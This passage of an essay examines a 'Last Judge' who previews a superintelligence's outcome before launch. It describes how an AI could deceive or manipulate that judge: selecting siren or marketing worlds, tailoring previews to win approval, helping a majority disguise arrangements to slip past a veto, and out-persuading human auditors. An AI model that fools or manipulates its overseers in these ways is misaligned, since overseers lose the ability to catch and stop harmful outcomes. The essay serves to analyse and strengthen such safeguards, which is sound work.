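According to Cederborg, nobody else would stop the launch. The AI would understand exactly what had happened but would see no mistake, because the faulty definitions determine its goal. The strange judge would know that the procedure rests on a misunderstanding, but it could expect that of anything designed by ordinary humans, so this would not alarm it. Cederborg adds that the living Steve wouldn't object even if he had a veto too, because he would not have joined the project if he had understood what was wrong with the goal.

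This last step is the weakest, at least against the Last Judge of 2004. Steve may not understand the design well enough to find its fault, but a judge who sees a preview only has to notice that fanatics are torturing people in the future it leads to. Cederborg's conclusion follows if Steve judges the plan without seeing where it leads, or if the preview doesn't show the torture.

The rest of the example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. An error in the extrapolation could just as well produce a judge who vetoes everything, which would be annoying but much safer. Asking the judge whether it is an improved version of the person the designers meant may also be a partial remedy, since the judge in the example knows that it did not begin as a human. It could answer with a second bit, separate from its verdict on the outcome. The question would help only if the judge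 answered honestly and understood "the person we meant" as the designers did, and their mistake was about that.

### Dave

A natural safeguard against strange judges is to require the improved mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. Most people would be alarmed if their improved selves thought the method of improvement was a terrible mistake. CEV includes a related condition, since Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to count only the parts of a person that the person would want counted.

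Cederborg uses a mind called Dave to show how this requirement can backfire. Dave approves of extrapolating somebody if, and only if, the result is Dave. Suppose the AI has ten candidates for an improved Steve, and one of them is Dave. The other nine notice that the requirement favors minds like Dave. They find this unacceptable and reject any procedure that includes the requirement, so they fail it. Only Dave passes, so he represents Steve because every reasonable version of Steve objects to minds like Dave. Dave approves of this outcome, and the living Steve doesn't see the problem.

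The requirement could do harm even if there were no Daves. The designers might make the same mistake in the procedure that produces the judge and in the one that sets the AI's goal. A mind that understood the mistake would veto the goal, but the requirement would exclude that mind because it would also disapprove of the procedure that produced it. The remaining candidates wouldn't understand the mistake, so they would let the launch go ahead.

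Both problems arise because the AI looks for a mind that approves. The designers could instead have it extrapolate Steve in only one way, and cancel the launch if that Steve objected to the method. A reasonable Steve who disliked the procedure would then stop it, and Dave would gain no advantage. This would fit Yudkowsky's rule that designers must never force an answer from a procedure that has proved inadequate. However, it would produce more false alarms, and the designers would have to avoid adjusting the method just to get a Steve who approved, because they would then be searching for an approving mind themselves.

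### If the extrapolation is in doubt

Designers want a judge because they aren't sure that the extrapolation works. If they use extrapolation to produce the judge, they have the same doubt about the judge. Asking an even better version of Steve to approve the improved Steve doesn't help, because somebody still has to specify how to produce the better version. Cederborg calls this circular. A living judge may be ignorant and easy to shock, but their mind doesn't depend on the designers' theory of minds.

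A small error in the extrapolation can also change the outcome. Cederborg imagines two groups of fanatics in a version of CEV where representatives negotiate on people's behalf. The slightly larger group has conflicting holy laws. One forbids any world that results from negotiating with heretics, while another requires believers to do everything they can to raise their children in the faith. The larger group ends up running the universe if the AI predicts that its representatives would negotiate, but the other group does if the AI predicts that they would refuse. An extrapolated judge with two conflicting principles could likewise say yes or no depending on one detail of the method.

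The designers can't solve this just by choosing how far to extrapolate. A judge extrapolated only a little from the living person may not understand what is wrong with the AI's goal, while further extrapolation might produce one who does but is likely to magnify the effects of any false assumption in the method. Cederborg argues that there is no objectively correct amount of extrapolation, and that a judge's failure to reach some insight would not by itself show that the designers had stopped too early.

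Some invented numbers illustrate how much the shared doubt could matter. Suppose a living judge catches 60 percent of disasters, whatever their cause. An extrapolated judge catches 99 percent of most kinds, but none of those caused by a mistake that is also built into the judge. If half of all disasters come from such shared mistakes, the extrapolated judge catches only 49.5 percent overall, fewer than the living one. The extrapolated judge is better only if shared mistakes cause less than about 39 percent of disasters.

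The objection is weaker if the designers can check the extrapolation in small steps. Yudkowsky rejects definitions that depend on their own result, such as defining wisdom as whatever people would mean by it if they were wiser. People can instead ask what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more facts and had longer to think, and then let that slightly wiser self answer the next question. A living person could follow the first few steps and confirm that the predicted self still made sense. Some doubt remains because a later step could go wrong where nobody alive could follow, but the designers have a reason to prefer a judge who has been extrapolated only a little.

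The designers could also test an extrapolated judge before relying on it, as Yudkowsky's rule about trusting only what works better than oneself would require, by planting faults in trial versions of CEV and seeing whether the judge found them. Cederborg notes in *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* that designers would build a more limited AI before CEV, and that AI could run these tests long before the launch. A judge who found faults that everyone on the team had missed would deserve some trust. But the designers can plant only faults they have thought of, and Cederborg worries about an assumption that nobody has noticed.

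Cederborg accepts that an extrapolated judge could help Bill, his example of an ordinary person with no special connection to the project. The judge might save Bill from a badly implemented AI, or might agree with him that the AI's goal was terrible. Cederborg thinks the judge could well be good for Bill overall if the AI's goal gives Bill real influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts. He finds it hard to see how the judge could be a net benefit if Bill lacks this influence. The judge might catch bugs that would have ruined the project, and so help the designers build a working AI that aims to hurt Bill. Cederborg compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

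Yudkowsky's rule that an incomprehensible "don't" deserves more trust than an incomprehensible "do" is a good reason to include an extrapolated judge. If the judge says no for reasons nobody understands, the designers should probably stop, since it may have seen something they missed. In both of Cederborg's examples, the danger comes from a strange mind's approval. Its objection would do much less harm, unless rivals are close behind.

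The designers could therefore let the extrapolated judge cancel the launch but still require a living judge to approve it. With the invented numbers above, if the two judge independently wherever the extrapolated judge has no blind spot, together they would catch about 80 percent of disasters, compared with 60 percent for the living judge alone, but they would also raise more false alarms. If the extrapolated judge missed a disaster because of a shared mistake, the living judge would have to recognize it in the preview.

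## Whether the judge could understand the outcome

A living judge can recognize a disaster only if the preview includes it and the judge understands what they see. Meeting both conditions is hard even with an honest AI, one that predicts as well as it can, answers every question truthfully and doesn't choose what to show in order to win approval. The outcome may be too large for one person to survey or too strange to follow.

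In Bostrom's example, the preview comes from a separate oracle. An AI could also describe its own plans in advance, according to the summary of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group on his book. This AI could be a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next, or a sovereign, which pursues long-range aims on its own. An AI running CEV would be a sovereign, so its description would have to cover everything it was ever going to do.

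Ten billion people living for a century add up to a trillion years of human life. A judge who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for a year would read about 44 million words, or one word for every 23,000 years of life. Yudkowsky hopes for trillions, quadrillions or octillions of lives, far more than the ten billion assumed here.

### Summaries

To summarize the outcome, the AI has to decide what matters enough to include. But the designers want a judge because they aren't sure the AI has learned what matters. Suppose it has learned that people care about health, wealth and company, but not that they want to make their own choices. It would truthfully report that all three had improved, and leave out who decides how people live because it hasn't learned that this matters.

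The designers could write the rule themselves as a checklist, but it would be as incomplete as the moral principles that Yudkowsky refuses to program in. He pictures human values as a sum of some 245 parts, so a judge with a ten-item checklist might learn that those ten had turned out well but nothing about the other 235. The checklist is still less dangerous than ten built-in principles, because the judge can ask about other things, whereas an AI that pursues only ten things may give up everything else to get more of them.

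### Flaws the AI doesn't know about

Grace makes a more general argument that a preview may not help. She imagines an AI that tries hard to listen and explain, but has misunderstood our values in a way that will lead to catastrophe:

- The future is big and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the AI has to summarize a great deal.
- The AI basically understands our values, so the details that would make the future worthless are probably subtle.
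- The judge will notice subtle details only if the AI points to them.
- The AI can point to them only if it knows that they might bother us.

If the AI were sure that a detail would bother us, it would presumably have changed its plan. If it had no idea, it wouldn't mention the detail. So the preview helps only in the narrow range of cases where the AI knows that something might bother people but isn't sure. The AI would also need to have this suspicion about every important value it had misunderstood, since missing even one completely could ruin the future. Grace therefore expects little from a preview by an AI that has misunderstood people's values and can't tell where its mistakes are.

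The second step is doubtful. A small gap in the AI's understanding can have obvious effects, because an AI that gives something no weight may sacrifice all of it for a slight gain in something it does value. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress but give no weight to their liberty. These robots lack only one or a few values, yet almost any scene from their world would show that something had gone wrong.

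The argument also assumes that the AI doesn't know what would bother us, but an AI can know this and still pursue something else if the designers defined its goal badly. The AI in Cederborg's example of the strange Steve understands exactly what went wrong. If such an AI is honest, the judge can ask it, "What in this outcome would upset me most if I saw it?" The AI can answer by predicting the judge's reaction, whether or not its goal includes the judge's values. The designers could test such predictions beforehand on films and news reports that the judge hasn't seen.

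So Grace's argument is strong against an AI that misunderstands people, but much weaker against one that understands them and has the wrong goal. Even in the second case, the answer would list whatever shocks the judge as they are now, including the harmless surprises of a good future, but would omit any flaw that the judge would recognize only after years of reflection.

Grace also worries that human oversight could make AIs too slow to compete with unsupervised ones. This matters less for a Last Judge, because the designers consult the judge once rather than at every decision.

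### Random scenes

A random sample avoids the need to decide which details are important. If a flaw touches a share q of all the details in the outcome, a judge who examines n of them at random comes across it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A judge who examines 1,000 details has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding a flaw that affects one detail in 1,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one that affects one in a million. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the rarer flaw, the judge would need to examine about three million details. At one minute per detail and eight hours a day, this would take 17 years, compared with about six days for the more common flaw.

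A flaw that affects only one person in a million could still leave 10,000 people in agony in a population of ten billion. The figures also assume that the judge recognizes the flaw whenever it appears. If the judge recognized it only half the time, the chance of finding the more common flaw would fall from 63 percent to 39 percent. Some flaws can be noticed only by comparing many scenes. For example, if everybody had come to live the same life, each scene might look pleasant on its own.

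The AI also needs a list to draw the sample from. If the list contains only the lives of biological humans, the sample will never include the artificial beings whom people torture on their own computers. Somebody has to decide who belongs on the list, which again requires a view about what matters.

It is also unclear how vivid the scenes could be if the AI predicts only abstract properties of the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible to predict, for example, that a particular person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years. He also discusses a requirement that the AI's simulations of people not be conscious. This requirement might limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals, and he worries that it might bias the extrapolation or keep the AI from working out what people would decide about some moral questions, such as which simulations are conscious.

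The weeping parents in his case of the infants would therefore be more like actors in a reconstruction. The AI would predict that many parents will grieve, then invent a typical couple. The scene might help the judge grasp what the statistic means, but it would be no better evidence than the statistic, though it would look far more certain. Bostrom's biographies of perhaps imaginary individuals have the same weakness. The judge also couldn't interview one of the mothers at length, because a simulation that could answer any question might have to be detailed enough to be a person.

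### Questioning the AI

A good question can cover the whole future. If the judge asks whether anyone is in constant agony, an honest AI that can predict this will mention the 10,000 people whom a sample of 1,000 scenes would almost certainly miss. But the judge has to think of the question, and the AI has to understand the words as the judge does. Otherwise, it might truthfully answer that nobody lives in that future against their will, even if someone had edited everyone's will to make this true.

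*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can question an AI on subjects they don't know. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers selected the questions so that the AI's original answer was right for exactly three of the four, and told participants that the AI was right most of the time. Participants got 55 percent right on their own and 71 percent after talking to the AI, but would have got 75 percent by always accepting its original answer.

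In 72 cases, participants were right although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from what it told them. In another 20, the AI had supported the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably not work on an AI whose mistaken beliefs were consistent. A superintelligence that had misunderstood human values might well have consistent mistaken beliefs.

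Their second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions each. For each question, they saw the AI's answer, which was again right three times in four, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73 percent right and those without it got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

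This result bears on Grace's argument because the AI's suggestions were meant to direct people's attention to its own possible mistakes. The participants didn't benefit, even though specialists in each subject judged that every list accompanying a wrong answer contained at least one suggestion likely to help a layperson find the mistake. The specialists considered only about 40 percent of all the suggestions useful.

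Participants' research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A Last Judge would be exposed to the same bias, since the judge would know that the AI had offered this outcome as what humanity wants. Another ten people, who saw no AI answers, also averaged 73 percent, but two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 others. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that finding an exceptional judge may be more useful than giving an ordinary one a list.

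### What to show the judge

Somebody also has to decide whether the judge should see the AI's conclusions or only the evidence it gathered. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, compared these options for people checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences on which a fact-checking AI had low confidence. People working alone got 69.3 percent right. Of nine other groups that saw various parts of the AI's work, only one did significantly better, getting 73.3 percent right. That group saw the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, but not its reasoning or verdict.

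People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71 percent for people without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did worse than people without help. Those who saw only the evidence did better than people without help when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. After the participants had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and a version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding, in which an AI's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

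This is a good reason to give the judge figures and scenes without the AI's assurance that all is well. But the fact-checkers were reading quotations from real websites and could look further online. The judge's only source of information about the future is the AI's predictions, so leaving out the assurance would prevent some undue trust but wouldn't help the judge check the figures and scenes.

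The judge could also hear two AIs argue, one for approving the outcome and one for canceling it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debates between two AIs with 68 people who held either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. The debates raised the share of claims they judged correctly from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single AI adviser, the share fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

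In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single adviser. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the people who read a debate still ended up only a little more accurate than chance.

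Two of the researchers' other results are relevant to a panel of judges. When they combined several people's votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not help. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone. The designers could therefore tell a judge to approve only when very confident, although only 28 percent of judgments in this experiment would have met that standard.

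Debate looks better in these two experiments than it probably would with an honest AI, because the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, where the AI's own answer was usually right, people who also read arguments for both sides did better when the AI was wrong, but not clearly better overall. Jain and colleagues found that a short debate neither helped nor harmed their fact-checkers.

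If the whole outcome is too much for one person to understand, the designers could divide it among several. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses how people might supervise AI-run safety research, points out that dividing a difficult judgment helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether that is true of the research it considers. Each part of a previewed outcome might also be acceptable when the whole is not. One person might accept the AI choosing everybody's work, and another might accept it choosing where everybody lives, while nobody considers whether people still run their own lives.

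All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed for scoring. Nobody can score a preview that way before the launch. Most participants spent minutes on a question, whereas a judge might have months. Recchia and colleagues also used AIs from 2023, which are far weaker than today's, let alone a superintelligence. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a Last Judge would be right. The tendency to trust an AI's conclusion too much is more likely to apply to a Last Judge, since people have more reason to defer to a more capable AI.

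The experiments may be too pessimistic in one respect. Jain and colleagues observe that humans are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. People know what they find horrible much better than most people know Lojban. But CEV is supposed to follow what people would want after extrapolation, and a living person is not an authority on that.

### How far an approval reaches

If the judge hears an explanation and readily agrees, as Fred would about box B, the approval is good evidence that the AI has found something people want. Approval is weaker evidence if the judge needs a long education first.

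Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what code Fred would want for a Friendly AI. Even with a crash course, Fred would need years before he could write that code. Different possible versions of him would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them as himself. A judge who took such a course would understand the outcome better, but would become a different judge from the one the designers chose.

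For wishes at long distance, the judge's approval is of little use, because the judge can't tell a wise but incomprehensible wish from a mistake. A veto may still be very useful. Yudkowsky's Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. He could veto the plan once somebody told him it would kill everyone he knows.

The judge might still have a reason to approve a wish that nobody alive understands. Yudkowsky thinks that he and the al-Qaeda programmers would let their medium-distance selves decide whether to follow their long-distance ones. The judge could similarly ask whether people with some years of further education, whose thinking the judge can still follow, would choose to trust their more distant selves. If they would, the judge would have the kind of comprehensible reason that Yudkowsky asks for. But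 the judge would be trusting a chain of predictions without being able to assess the wish at the end of it. Since Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep track of distance as it extrapolates, the preview could at least mark which parts of the outcome the judge could not understand.

The finished world might be easier to understand than the wishes behind it. Yudkowsky would like CEV to choose a few background rules for everyone, like the present rule that people grow old and die, and not to arrange the details of anyone's life. He wants people to be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time, which would make them easier to understand than any modern legal system. A judge could then read the rules themselves instead of a summary. But a judge could read a one-line rule, such as that people may do whatever they like with their own computing power, without realizing that it could allow torture.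 Yudkowsky also leaves these requirements out of the initial dynamic, so the judge can't count on getting a short list of rules.

The judge can't foresee what the rules would lead to, or why people would want them, without hearing the reasons. But Yudkowsky wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". He fears that people who argue with their own extrapolated wishes will invent objections to a good answer, and a judge who looks for faults has to take that risk. Hearing the reasons in private would protect everyone else but not the judge. Yudkowsky's attitude to CEV might help, since he says that it has no moral authority and that he isn't obliged to adopt its opinions. A judge who agreed could read the reasons, remain unconvinced and say no.

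An AI built to keep quiet may also have no human-readable reasons, only an enormous calculation about billions of minds. The designers would have to add a component to explain the calculation. Any explanation short enough for the judge to follow would omit most of the calculation, so the component would need its own rule for what matters.

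## Whether the judge could be manipulated

A preview could lead the judge to a wrong answer in three ways. First, an AI with the wrong goal might deceive the judge on purpose. Second, even if nobody means to deceive anyone, some process might select the outcome, or the explanation of it, because judges tend to approve of such things. Even a truthful explanation can mislead if it was selected this way. Third, something in the preview might damage the judge's mind by accident.

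### Deliberate deception

An AI with the wrong goal has the same reason to keep a judge from stopping it as to keep people from rewriting the goal. If it predicted that the judge would give an accurate preview a 0, it would serve its goal better by showing the judge something else.

It might not even have to lie. Stuart Armstrong, who applied the unilateralist's curse to geoengineering, imagines a superintelligence that is actually evil but that people have confined. It can only design possible futures, present them for inspection and supply a plan for bringing about any future the inspectors approve, and it has to do all this honestly. Its one freedom is the choice of which futures to present. Armstrong argues that this is enough:

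1. The inspectors have some way of judging a future. It includes their values, the summaries they ask for, how they follow up first impressions and any clever tricks for finding out what is really going on.
2. All of this is far simpler than the future they are inspecting.
3. The AI can therefore design a future that passes every check and contains as much misery as possible wherever the checks don't reach.

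Armstrong calls the result a siren world. The one he describes at first looks complicated, wrong and frightening, with a hint of something more. As the inspector digs deeper, patterns appear, and the inspector seems to learn both what this future is like and what makes a life worthwhile. The inspector comes to see every doubt as further proof that the AI understands human values. Armstrong can imagine falling for this himself.

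A good Last Judge might be shocked by a good future at first and accept it only after hearing it explained. The philosophers in the case of the infants also explain away a first shock, and the designers want a judge tolerant enough to listen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A judge has to be open to persuasion, or no future that is shocking at first could pass. But the distinction protects the judge only if the judge can tell persuasion from manipulation.

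Armstrong's confined AI has to answer honestly, so inspectors who are allowed to question it could expose a siren world by asking what about it would upset them most. A siren world is therefore most dangerous when the AI can lie, or when the judge can view the world but can't ask questions about it.

### Marketing worlds

Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. If a siren world is possible, it is among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs it, so a search for the future that inspectors would rate highest might find it. The search would also find seductive futures that really are good, perhaps many more of them than siren worlds, because a siren world needs a vast apparatus to hide its misery.

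He expects the highest ratings to go to what he calls marketing worlds, rather than to either of these kinds. Marketing worlds needn't hide any horror, but everything in them serves to impress the inspector, much as wiring people's mouths into a smile produces smiles more reliably than making people happy. In another of his examples, two superintelligences compete for an observer's score. One looks after independent people who really are happy, and the other controls puppets that look human and can display any feeling. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't spend all their time proving they are happy. Extra checks don't solve the problem. If a summary and an automatic test screen the futures before a person sees them, the search will favor futures that pass both and also appeal to the person.

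A commenter objected that this doesn't show marketing worlds to be bad. Let A be how good a future really is and B how good it seems to the inspector. Armstrong has good reason to think that the future with the highest B doesn't have the highest A, but that doesn't mean its A is low. If A and B are unrelated among the acceptable futures, the one with the highest B will on average be as good as one picked from them at random. If B is people's best estimate of A, the future with the highest B is still their best choice.

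Armstrong replied that seeming good takes effort that could have gone into being good. Similarly, a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples.

The commenter is right that different peaks prove nothing by themselves, and Armstrong's reply works only if faking a good future takes less effort than creating one. Suppose a civilization divides 100 units of effort between improving people's lives and putting on a show for an inspector. If a unit of show impresses the inspector twice as much as a unit spent on lives, all 100 units go to show in the best-looking future, and nobody benefits. If a unit of show impresses the inspector half as much, no effort goes to show in the best-looking future, which is also the best one. Fooling an inspector who could visit everyone would take a lot of effort. But a Last Judge reads at most some millions of words about billions of people, and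 arranging a few thousand charming scenes takes far less effort than creating ten billion good lives. Armstrong probably has the stronger argument for a judge in that position.

However, a marketing world need not be as bad as a siren world. A galaxy of puppets that feel nothing is about as bad as extinction, but a siren world full of hidden misery is much worse.

### Aiming at a yes

Armstrong recommends searching less. Suppose that one possible future in 10^100 is acceptable, and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^102 random futures would find about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds. A search of 10^122 would find about 100 siren and marketing worlds, and one of these would rank first. Armstrong agreed with a commenter that taking the first future that passes would work better still. With these figures, the chance of that future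 being a siren or marketing world would be about 1 in 10^20.

Marketing worlds are a weaker objection to a Last Judge than to an AI that proposes whatever people would rate most highly. The judge doesn't rank futures, the designers stop at the first yes, and CEV doesn't search for whatever the judge would like best. This would change if some part of the process began to aim at the judge's approval.

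The designers might do this without noticing. Suppose that 10 percent of designs lead to good outcomes, 1 percent to disasters the judge would miss, and 89 percent to disasters the judge would notice. If every try is a fresh design, the one that passes has a 10/11 chance (91 percent) of being good, however many tries it took. Now suppose that the judge explains each veto, the designers repair whatever the judge noticed, and half of the repairs only hide the fault. Every design eventually passes, but only 54.5 percent are good and 45.5 percent are hidden disasters. The repairs also raise the chance of a good outcome from 10 percent on a single try to 54.5 percent, so the designers would badly want to hear the judge's reasons.

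The extrapolation could also optimize for the judge's approval. When Yudkowsky suggested the donors' veto in 2010, he admitted that CEV would need another amendment so that it didn't "deliberately try to sneak just over the veto barrier". This could happen even with the right goal and good designers, because extrapolated people who know about the veto may adapt their wishes to it. For example, a majority that wanted slaves but expected the donors to reject open slavery might settle for the harshest arrangement the donors would tolerate.

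This matters more for a Last Judge than for the donors. The donors' extrapolated selves would understand the arrangement, so it would have to be at least barely acceptable to them. It would only have to look acceptable to a living judge, and the majority could get much more of what it wanted by disguising the arrangement than by softening it. Arbital's remedy is to delete extrapolated people's thoughts about the check. This should remove the motive for disguise, but it doesn't affect whatever part of the AI writes the preview.

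That part could mislead the judge about an outcome nobody had tailored. The designers might train it on practice previews, for instance, and reward it when test readers call a preview clear and convincing. Suppose the judge would approve a certain disaster after one accurate preview in ten, depending on which scenes it includes and in what order. If the AI drafts 20 previews and shows the one most likely to win approval, and the judge's reactions to them are independent, the chance that at least one would work is

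1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

The AI can pick an occasion on which the judge would be wrong, without making the judge less discerning or saying anything false. A random sample of scenes has a great advantage here, because nobody chose the scenes to please the judge.

### Harm by accident

Arbital also warns that merely looking at the inner workings of a CEV algorithm could be dangerous, since the simulated future might contain "directly mind-hacking cognitive hazards". These could harm the judge without anyone intending it. The people of that future might enjoy music that no present-day listener could bear to turn off, or take for granted an argument that would drive a present-day reader to despair. They would have grown up with such things and perhaps altered their minds to cope with them.

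An accident of this kind wouldn't particularly favor a yes. The judge might approve, cancel or stop responding, and a lack of response is safe if the AI needs a yes to start. The designers could lower the risk further by having a simple machine in the room ask the judge some prearranged questions before it accepts a 1. If the judge no longer knew their own name, or now thought torture was fine, the machine would return a 0. This check would occasionally cancel a good outcome because the judge had learned something profound, but that seems acceptable unless rivals are close behind.

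A written summary is probably safer to show the judge than vivid scenes, and either should be safer than the raw simulation. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against, because an AI trying to get the judge's approval would look for gaps in the safeguards.

### Experiments on persuasion

How easily an AI could persuade a judge to say yes is partly an empirical question. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that AIs with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit them. They analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the partner was human.

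The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AIs moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

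The 48 percent figure comes closest to a Last Judge's decision, because it counts people who went from no to yes in one sitting. But these people had little at stake and no warning, whereas the judge could take months and would know that the AI might be faulty. Also, someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing good arguments hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Other findings suggest that these participants would not have noticed if they had. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something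 similar in four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AIs allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect, and that instructing the AI to use only accurate information made its case for the conspiracy much weaker. Neither finding would help a Last Judge much, because a correction is useless after an irrevocable launch and an AI trying to deceive the judge won't follow the instruction.

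In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

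The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to influence never encountered the subject. When it had a chance, it inserted a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasion experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AIs' persuasiveness in such studies has not carried over to the real world.

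A Last Judge, however, is like a participant in a persuasion experiment. The designers put the judge in a room to consider one subject for as long as it takes, so the obstacle that protected the voters is gone. The relevant figure is therefore closer to 21 points than to 1. Noticing the persuasion didn't protect people either. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for "trying to persuade" them, but it still changed their minds.

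All these figures are averages over people who weren't chosen for good judgment, so we can't infer from them how likely one carefully chosen judge would be to give in. They also come from existing AIs, which are presumably much less persuasive than a superintelligence would be. Tadepalli's argument is a reason not to expect every capable AI to be extraordinarily persuasive, but designers would be reckless to rely on it here.

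### The isolated room

The isolated room described in Arbital, which lets out only a single digit, would limit the damage from manipulation. A further rule that no verdict may help improve later previews would apply the same idea to the AI, though the two defenses address different dangers.

| Defense | Deliberate deception | Selection for approval | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, isolated | Protects others, not the judge | No effect | Protects others, not the judge |
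| Only a 1 or 0 comes out | Limits the AI to winning a false yes | Hides what the judge disliked | Keeps the harm in the room |
| Designers learn nothing more after a 0 | No effect on the judge | Prevents repairs that only hide faults | Protects the designers |
| No verdict improves later previews | No effect in a first preview | Prevents practice at winning approval | No effect |

Isolating the judge is worthwhile because a deceived judge could otherwise come out and win over the whole team, or smuggle out instructions that the AI had disguised as advice. But isolation also separates the judge from friends who might notice strange behavior. And since a single 1 from the judge launches the AI irrevocably, a deceptive AI only needs to trick the judge into outputting that one bit.

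Explosives that go off if the judge answers 0 would make the judge easier to deceive, because the judge would already want an excuse to answer 1. The designers could get the same secrecy by isolating the judge in comfort after a veto, for years if necessary.

The rule about later previews must also cover rehearsals, because if test readers' verdicts have shaped the AI's writing, it may have learned to please judges before it meets the real one. The designers could still correct it for inaccuracy if they checked its statements against known facts rather than readers' satisfaction.

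A judge who can send only one digit out of the room can still receive millions of words from a superintelligence, and could be deceived by them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested limits on an AI's messages. An ordinary AI in their study wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When they held AIs to about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, to match the debaters, the AIs' advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limited AIs were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so the restriction helped but didn't make them harmless. Restricting the superintelligence this way would also leave the judge knowing less about the outcome, and even an honest preview already has to omit nearly everything.

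The designers could instead restrict the AI's choice of what to show. Before the AI computes an outcome, they could decide on the format, the questions and which statistics to include, and they could use dice to select the scenes. They could also draw the judge by lot from a pool of qualified people after sealing the preview, so that the AI couldn't tailor it to one person's weaknesses. These measures would prevent most attempts to win approval by choosing what the judge sees, but they wouldn't stop the AI from inventing the statistics and the scenes.

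A delay before the verdict might help against persuasion in particular. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring in ordinary politics, but the fading would come too late for a judge who gives a single verdict on the last day of reading. The designers could take the preview away and ask for the verdict six months later. But the participants had gone back to their normal lives, while an isolated judge would have little else to think about, so the effect might fade less. The judge might also forget sound reasons as fast as bad ones, and remember only the weeping parents.

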